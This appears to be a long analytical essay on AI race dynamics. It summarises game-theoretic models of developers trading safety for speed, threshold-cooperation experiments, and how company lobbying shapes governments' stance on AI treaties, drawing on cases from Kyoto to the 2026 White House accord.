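The hope of a government bailout can also encourage risk, because a bailout would cap a company's losses before bankruptcy did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this hope alongside pressures that push AI developers towards risk whatever the law says, such as overconfident founders and the race for market share. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, which would then have its own money at stake and a reason to inspect them. But insurers also have finite assets, and remedies of this kind depend on somebody being left to bring a claim. They may not deter a company from risking human extinction if it realises that nobody could sue afterwards.

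### Racing without knowing the rival's strength

So far the company has made its decision alone, but rivals increase the risks it takes. Most later models of this problem cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

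Suppose nobody knows anybody's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

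| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad as disaster (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises it too. If the two hostile teams learn each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result depends on the assumption that teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Later models that allow reactions give different results for openness.

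### When the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model of a race already under way, the possible catastrophe doesn't affect whether each side prefers to deploy first or let its rival do so, because it is equally likely and equally harmful either way. Suppose the AI costs $0.1 trillion to deploy and has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the winner gains $1 trillion and the loser gets nothing. If it is not, each side loses $3 trillion. Deploying first is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.1, an expected loss of $1.1 trillion, while letting the rival deploy means an expected loss of $1.5 trillion. So each side hurries to deploy even though it expects a loss. If the disaster cost each side $30 trillion instead, the expected losses would be $14.6 trillion and $15 trillion, and deploying first would still be better by the same $0.4 trillion.

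Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example with a $3 trillion disaster, it runs from $0.2 trillion, above which going first beats going second, to $3.2 trillion, above which deploying is worthwhile in its own right. A larger disaster widens the region by raising only the upper end.

One remedy is a penalty that only the side that deploys would pay. Tan calculates that it would have to be twice the damage the disaster does to each side, or $6 trillion here, to make a racer as cautious as someone who cared about both sides equally. The company would have to deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment, and would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Nobody would then have to sue for the money after an extinction, but the penalty would still be limited by what the company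 could afford, and Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral for global ruin. He argues that a smaller sum would still help, mostly against accidents that people survive.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if each side is certain that the other will deploy. If a company is unsure about its rival, its best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to deploy. It does better to wait if that probability is below 73 per cent in the $3 trillion example, or below 97 per cent in the $30 trillion example. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once there is any real doubt about the rival, and a treaty that creates such doubt can do some good even if it has loopholes.

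### When rivals can watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

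In this model, two companies each develop a technology at full speed until they decide to stop for good. Developing it further adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, while using existing technology is safe. Applied to small steps, the break-even rule means that a company continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, it would accept a 5 per cent risk to earn 8 per cent more. Part of that gain comes from customers who leave the rival, so two closely matched companies will usually go further than a company with no serious rival.

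If two rival companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither will race past a certain point. Beyond it, each would stop if the other did, so either can stop knowing that its rival will see this and follow. If the news takes months to arrive, the company that stops first may fall behind before its rival notices. With a long enough delay, both may keep racing until disaster, which is certain if neither stops. Distrust has the same effect. If each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, the race ends in disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither could do better by changing only its own plan. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

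The same two economists let companies change speed at any time in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, and danger arises only when the leading company gets ahead of it. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. What happens then depends on the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of companies that have outrun safety:

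- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing makes both companies richer than keeping pace with safety research would, even allowing for the risk, and they race.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against a rival that never slows, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at nine-tenths of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to restrain the companies. Secrecy weakens this restraint because, between the two boundaries, companies that can hide a new model until they release it will keep to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short.

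This is the most hopeful of the models, since it shows that companies with no concern for the public could restrain themselves without a government. But the companies count only their own lost profits, so they may not start pacing themselves until the danger is far above the level the public would accept. And if safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategies that would otherwise produce restraint.

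### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A company racing to develop AI hurries because it wants to come first and because it ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the rewards and reduces the chance of winning a commercial prize.

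In the race, the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint profit, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are not findings. Gan took both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories chose that pace. The model's contribution is the comparison with the common rule, and with races in which only one of the two forces is at work:

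| What drives each laboratory | Cut in hazard it requires before accepting a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The first column of figures shows how the contest and the externality combine. With impatience alone, a laboratory would require each month of waiting to cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. The contest raises that requirement by 2.5 points, to 2.75. The externality then triples it to about 8.3, because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Since the two forces multiply, the share of the risk due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe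 from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

That average depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent and the externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 12 per cent, no contest of any strength would produce a race at the assumed pace. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but he argues that the risk should be higher in a rapid takeoff. His externality is also narrower than MIRI's. It covers the harm that one laboratory does to the other two but not the harm to the public, so the common rule is the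 best pace only for the laboratories.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three laboratories adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The careful laboratory removes its own contribution to the danger, but the others still compete for the prize and ignore most of the harm they do. A shared promise would not hold either, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

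Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. If every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, racing laboratories would use all the rest for capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent. It would be 4 per cent if a common rule also set the pace. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

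### What changes across borders

Gan considers three laboratories in one country and leaves out foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh also write about companies, though they suggest that both their models might fit competition between the United States and China. Tan's players are states, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be companies or states.

The difference matters most for the remedies. One government can impose a common rule on all its laboratories or make them post collateral. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, points out that Tan's remedies all need a coercive authority, and that none exists above states. A company abroad may have nothing that a court in the coalition could seize. Its development is also harder to observe, which lengthens the delays that keep companies racing in *Racing to Ruin*.

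The company's own government could restrain it, and would have more reason to than the company does, but less than the world as a whole. Suppose a country has a twentieth of the world's people and would receive half of the $10 trillion gain. If its government counts only its own citizens' share of the $1,000 trillion damage, it stands to gain $5 trillion and lose $50 trillion, so it breaks even when the chance of the damage is 9 per cent. That is well below the company's 33 per cent but nine times the world's limit.

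None of these papers models a company that stays free while a treaty binds its competitors. Their formulas suggest that such a company may be in less of a hurry than it was before the treaty. It has more to gain, since it can take customers from rivals that the treaty bars from responding, but it also has a more comfortable position to lose. In a worked example in *Racing to Ruin*, with the parameters that Fudenberg and Koh use for their charts, two companies that race side by side to the limit run a 78 per cent risk of disaster. If one of them is frozen at the start, the other stops sooner, after running a 44 per cent risk. The treaty has weakened the competition but not the externality, so the remaining risk is still terrible for everyone else.

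Two things could cancel that improvement. First, if several capable companies stay outside, they race each other, and in Gan's model the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 with three and 81 with four. Second, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint can depend on each company being able to start racing again if the other does. A company whose government has joined a treaty can no longer make that threat, unless the treaty lets the coalition lift its cap in response.

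### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

Economists have tested part of this theory by having people play for money in groups that must cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. The experiments concern climate change, but they test whether people hold back from a threshold when they do not know where it is, which matters as much for AI.

Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can enforce itself when countries know the threshold for disaster. If everyone else is doing just enough to avoid disaster, a country that shirks will cause one that harms itself too, so it does its part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) later calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold this incentive can withstand, and tested the result with 500 students in Germany, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

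The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every member received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed. If the total fell short of a threshold, which averaged 150 chips, every member lost €15 out of a starting sum of €31. Some groups knew the exact threshold, and others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it after the contributions. The players first announced non-binding pledges, then contributed in secret.

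An expensive chip costs the player who buys it €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the threshold could be anywhere between 145 and 155, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to that player, so it pays. When the range is 140 to 160, the chip cuts the chance by a twentieth, which is worth €0.75, and it no longer pays. The dividing line is a range 15.8 chips wide (15 divided by 0.95). Behaviour changed almost exactly there:

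| Threshold | Results for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group cut the risk by 7%, and none avoided it | 18% |

A group facing a range of 140 to 160 could have made itself perfectly safe by contributing 160 chips, only five more than it would have needed under the range just above it in the table, but none did. Most players in the widest range gave either nothing or just their ten cheap chips. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its training data looks like the equivalent of contributing a cheap chip, and forgoing the next model altogether would be like contributing an expensive one. *Threshold uncertainty,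 early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups still cooperate more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

Cooperation can survive more uncertainty about a danger threshold when the potential loss is larger. The students in the experiments stood to lose only €15 each. If they had stood to lose €100, by the same theory cooperation could have survived a range of uncertainty up to 105 chips wide, so even the range from 100 to 200 could have supported it. Extinction is a much bigger loss, so the experiments don't rule out voluntary restraint on AI, even though nobody can locate its danger threshold to within a few per cent. Whether restraint holds depends on how much of that loss the decision-maker considers. A company that counts only its own value has less to lose, so it is less likely to hold back when the threshold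 is uncertain.

### Developers would die too

One objection is that companies already have the strongest possible reason to be careful, because the costs would not fall only on others. Their owners and staff would be among the dead and could not enjoy the profits. The models offer some support for this. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, people who fear death far more than defeat have a low e, and when e is 0.1, even five competing teams take every precaution.

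The break-even risk changes little if the company also counts the lives of its staff. If it has 5,000 staff and values each life at $10 million, their deaths would add $50 billion to its losses and lower the break-even risk from 33 to 32 per cent. At $100 million a life, it falls to 25 per cent. The staff are less than a millionth of humanity, so a company that counted their deaths in full would still leave out almost all the harm.

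But people make a company's decisions, and few people would accept a one-in-four chance of dying to make their employer richer. A founder who is already a billionaire gains little from more money. If such a person would refuse any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing them, their private limit would match the world's limit in the first example, even if they cared about no one else. This is the strongest part of the objection, and it means the externality alone cannot explain why well-informed leaders continue.

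Companies outside an agreement take larger risks partly because people disagree about the odds. Gan's collected estimates include 75 per cent for a fast takeoff, 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and researchers' medians of 5 to 10 per cent. All are above 1 per cent, but someone who wants to continue can reject them because no experiment can settle the matter in advance. Competition also selects for optimists. If ten companies judge the danger differently and any of them can go ahead, the most confident one will, and it is the most likely to have underestimated the risk. An agreement strengthens this selection if the governments that worry most join first, since the companies left outside will then tend to be those whose leaders and governments worry least.

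Companies take even larger risks when they believe that somebody else will build the technology anyway. A developer's own life is then in danger whatever it decides, so what matters is how its decision changes that danger. Suppose a company thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. It thinks a rival's project would have a 15 per cent chance, and that the rival is 80 per cent likely to go ahead if the company holds back. Holding back then leaves a 12 per cent chance of dying, so going first is safer if it would stop the rival from building its version. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the feared disaster, so it is strongest for those who are most afraid. He finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though they cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

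The calculation depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. If the company thought that chance was only 50 per cent, holding back would leave a 7.5 per cent chance of dying, and going first would be more dangerous. An agreement that bound most of the capable companies could therefore change the minds of some leaders outside it, because fear for their own lives would start to count against going ahead. It would not sway leaders who think the danger is imaginary.

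## How company opposition reaches a government's decision

Only governments can join a treaty, so a company's fear of losing profit matters only if it changes what its government does. MIRI assumes it will, even when joining would benefit the country as a whole.

### Why a smaller interest can win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a treaty would cost five AI companies a total of $14 billion and bring the other 340 million Americans benefits worth $24 billion. Each company would lose $2.8 billion, so it would be willing to pay for lobbyists. Each citizen would gain about $70, and one more letter to Congress is very unlikely to decide whether they get it. Most citizens therefore leave the lobbying to others, which makes them free riders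 within their own country.

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built a model of this in *Protection for Sale* (1994), which explains how industries obtain tariffs. Their government cares about national welfare and about contributions from organised groups. The letter a stands for the weight it puts on welfare, or the contributions it would give up for an extra dollar of it. An industry will pay up to the amount it would lose, so in a simplified version the government joins a treaty if

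a × (welfare gain) > loss of organised companies.

The welfare gain counts everyone, including the companies, so in the example it is $24 billion minus $14 billion, or $10 billion. The government therefore joins only if a is above 1.4. A government that valued welfare and contributions equally would refuse to join, even though joining would make the country $10 billion better off.

A loss of 14 is also what the company in the earlier two-company example suffered when only its own country joined. If the welfare gain stays at 10, the other cases from that example give these thresholds:

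| Rule | Who joins | Company's loss | Government joins if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1.5 per unit | Company's country only | 14 | 1.4 |
| Cost of 1.5 per unit | Both countries | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Compute cap | Company's country only | 64 | 6.4 |
| Compute cap | Both countries | 40 | 4.0 |

Undercutting nearly doubles the threshold for the smaller rule. The true difference is probably larger, because a treaty that also restrained the rival would make the country safer and so increase the welfare gain.

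Organised supporters can offset organised opponents. If groups expecting a third of the public's $24 billion gain also hired lobbyists, their $8 billion would reduce the net loss of organised interests to $6 billion, and any a above 0.6 would be enough for the government to join.

The model may overstate the influence of contributions. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted it to American trade barriers in 1999, they found that the government weighted welfare dozens of times more heavily than contributions. A government with that weighting would accept even the compute cap if it believed in the benefits. Companies might therefore achieve more by changing what officials believe than by contributing money. If officials become convinced that a treaty would give a hostile rival the lead, they will expect joining to reduce welfare, and no value of a will make it worthwhile. Officials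 also depend on the companies for much of what they know about AI, which makes them easier to convince.

### Thirty-four senators

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain with foreign governments while also needing approval at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so a company that cannot stop the talks can still prevent a deal by shrinking its own country's win-set.

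A small win-set sometimes helps a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature will accept nothing less. But it raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, where a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it ratified. Foreign governments that expect this will offer less.

The United States can ratify only an unusually narrow range of treaties. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty. Senators from the 17 least populous states could therefore block one, although only about 7 per cent of Americans live in those states.

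Suppose that senators decide by the Grossman–Helpman rule and that their values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 3. A treaty imposing the smaller rule on American companies alone would win 53 votes, which is an ordinary majority but 14 short of the 67 needed for ratification. If the treaty also bound the foreign rival, it would win 75 votes and pass. The compute cap would win no votes either way. Real senators' values are not spread so evenly, but the example shows that when ratification requires a two-thirds majority, companies' fear of being undercut can be enough to block a treaty.

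Presidents can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2015. The next president can leave just as easily, as Donald Trump did. A ban on large training runs would also almost certainly need a new law to bind private companies, and passing one usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.

### The Kyoto precedent

The best-documented case of companies citing free riders to oppose a treaty concerns climate change. In 1989, oil, coal, car, chemical and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against mandatory emission cuts. In 1995, governments agreed that the next climate treaty would set no new commitments for developing countries, including China and India. The companies could then object to the exemption of competitors in those countries as well as to the cost of the cuts.

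On 25 July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without setting new commitments for developing countries over the same period. That autumn, business groups including the Global Climate Coalition paid for a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work."

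Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 without the commitments the Senate wanted. The protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level. President Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected it, telling senators that it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would damage the economy. A State Department briefing note from that June advised an official to tell the Global Climate Coalition that Bush had made the decision partly because of the coalition's input.

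Trade unions that feared for their members' jobs also supported the companies' position, and Byrd represented coal miners. Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution too, because they read it as an instruction to get a better deal. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators the companies had persuaded. The companies later split, with Shell leaving the Global Climate Coalition in 1998 and Ford in 1999.

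### Free riders or domestic losers

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged the usual reading of this history in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found little evidence that free riding drives climate policy. They concluded that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riders. Europe, for example, started its carbon market in 2005, after the United States had abandoned Kyoto. They argue that climate policy depends on conflict within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. On this view, coal companies would have fought Kyoto even if China had agreed to cuts, and the lack of Chinese cuts only made their campaign more persuasive.

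Later events give this view some support. Nearly every country, including China, joined the Paris Agreement and set its own target. Robert Murray, who owned a large coal company, still urged Trump to leave, while ExxonMobil urged him to stay. Other countries' participation was the same for both companies, but coal had far more to lose from any limit on emissions.

In a 2023 reply, Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg argued that the evidence does not count against free riding. In the ten-country example, an outsider cuts one unit of pollution however much the others cut, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. The standard theory therefore predicts unconditional policies. Free riding shows up in how far each country's effort falls short of what would be best for all of them together, which is much harder to observe.

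Both explanations can also be true of the same company. In the two-company example, universal membership would remove less than half of the company's loss under either rule. The rest is the kind of domestic loss that Aklin and Mildenberger emphasise. If the example is roughly right, binding every rival would weaken companies' opposition to a cap and take away their best public argument, but they would still have most of their financial reason to oppose it.

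### What AI companies have asked for

AI companies have cited foreign competition to argue against rules at home. In early 2025 the White House invited advice on its AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the replies. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic cited China's progress to argue for both closer government testing of powerful models and fewer barriers to deployment. It added that energy shortages might force American developers to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

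Politicians repeated the argument but did not always give the companies what they wanted. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The companies have since spent much more on lobbying. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO, a group that investigates government, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most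 of any big technology company.

These totals include money spent lobbying for regulation. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a company that lobbies for them is trying to hold back its rivals.

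The same split appears in election spending. Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic forbade the use of its donations on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

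The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts the total lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, Leading the Future lost the general election race on which it had spent the most, a Senate race in South Carolina that received $4.8 million.

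In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, and loses much of this advantage once voters pay attention. Voters are now paying attention to AI, which should weaken companies' influence over whether a government joins a treaty. Companies would have more influence over the treaty's technical annexes, such as the one defining a training run.

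The sums spent so far are also a poor guide to what companies would spend to fight a compute cap. The $79 million is about one 6,500th of the computing commitments that Anthropic alone reportedly made in eleven months, so the industry could afford a far larger campaign. It would have a reason to run one, because a cap would threaten much of what its spending on computing is meant to earn.

### The European campaigns

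European companies have campaigned against the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens and Renault signed an open letter warning that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. A month earlier, OpenAI's Altman had said that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he later withdrew the threat.

The AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, lobbied their own governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules in the EU AI Act for the large general-purpose models these companies were building, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding rules, with the strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November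 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

This is the closest case so far to the path that MIRI describes. National companies feared foreign competitors, and their governments raised this concern in negotiations with other governments. The companies won delays and concessions but did not stop the law. Unlike with a treaty, however, a member state cannot stay out of an EU law that it dislikes.

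### Lobbying against a treaty

None of these campaigns was about a treaty to limit AI. Governments have not begun to negotiate a compute cap, so companies have had none to lobby against. Even if companies had lobbied against one, American disclosures would reveal little, because lobbyists must report which issues they raise but not which side they take.

One binding AI treaty exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities but lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, as the United States had sought during the talks. The result suits companies, but that does not prove they asked for it.

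The forecast of company opposition therefore relies on analogy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint much as they lobby against regulation now. He adds that these companies choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they may use their own systems to sway public opinion. But he considers company influence a reversible obstacle, unlike the spread of better training algorithms, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo.

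The analogy is imperfect because a company that objects to a state law on the grounds that China has no equivalent has given a reason to want a treaty that includes China. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. That argument against the United States pausing alone would lose much of its force if China paused too. A company might make the same argument sincerely or as cover for opposing any limit, and it is impossible to tell which from its lobbying against domestic rules.

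Public opposition to treaties has come more clearly from policy analysts. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that if the United States accepts limits, other countries will catch up or race ahead. They add that inspectors would need deep access to valuable models, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. They favour international dialogue but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding constraints.

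Company leaders have meanwhile asked for international rules. On 17 June 2026, technology executives lunched privately with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly called for a coalition led by the United States. But The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, citing anonymous sources, attributes the proposal to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, while OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards. The meeting produced no binding commitments.

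This counts against the idea that AI companies oppose every agreement, but it is weaker evidence against MIRI's forecast. The proposed coalition would have governed access to advanced models and trade in chips without capping training, and it would have excluded China. A company could support it without giving up its next model, and might gain from easier access to allied markets. The G7 Research Group (2026) observed that leaving out China weakens any claim that the framework is universal.

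Altman and Amodei went further at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, where they asked governments to write shared rules for AI. Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two men favour. Their companies both sell closed models, and a costly safety regime might burden their open-weight competitors more.

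### The American position

The US government has publicly rejected global control of AI while starting to discuss narrower measures with China. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed.

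That week, however, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI, according to China's commerce ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Such a channel would place very little burden on companies and would not limit what they build. Roytburg points out that it resembles something Amodei had requested the day before the summit.

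At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, although it allows that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

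Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the signatories disagreed about what should come next. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Sacks's position illustrates a form of influence that does not appear in lobbying records, since an official who comes from the industry may share its views without any company persuading him.

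But the administration also acts against AI companies when it sees a threat to national security. In June, days before the G7 lunch, it forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models. Company opposition is therefore only one reason the administration might refuse a treaty. Officials who want the United States to dominate AI could reject a compute cap even if every American company supported it.

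Six other governments, including those of France and Canada, went slightly further on 9 November, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Joining without their own government was easier for OpenAI and Anthropic because the text required so little of them.

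### Company influence in China

Chinese leaders speak more warmly of international cooperation. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI more widely. Pakistan, one of the organization's founding members, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

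None of this commits China to a cap. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Xi also calls AI a strategic technology and has told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. One of his main requests to Trump in September was looser American controls on chip exports. Chinese AI companies want the same thing, so they have little need to lobby for it.

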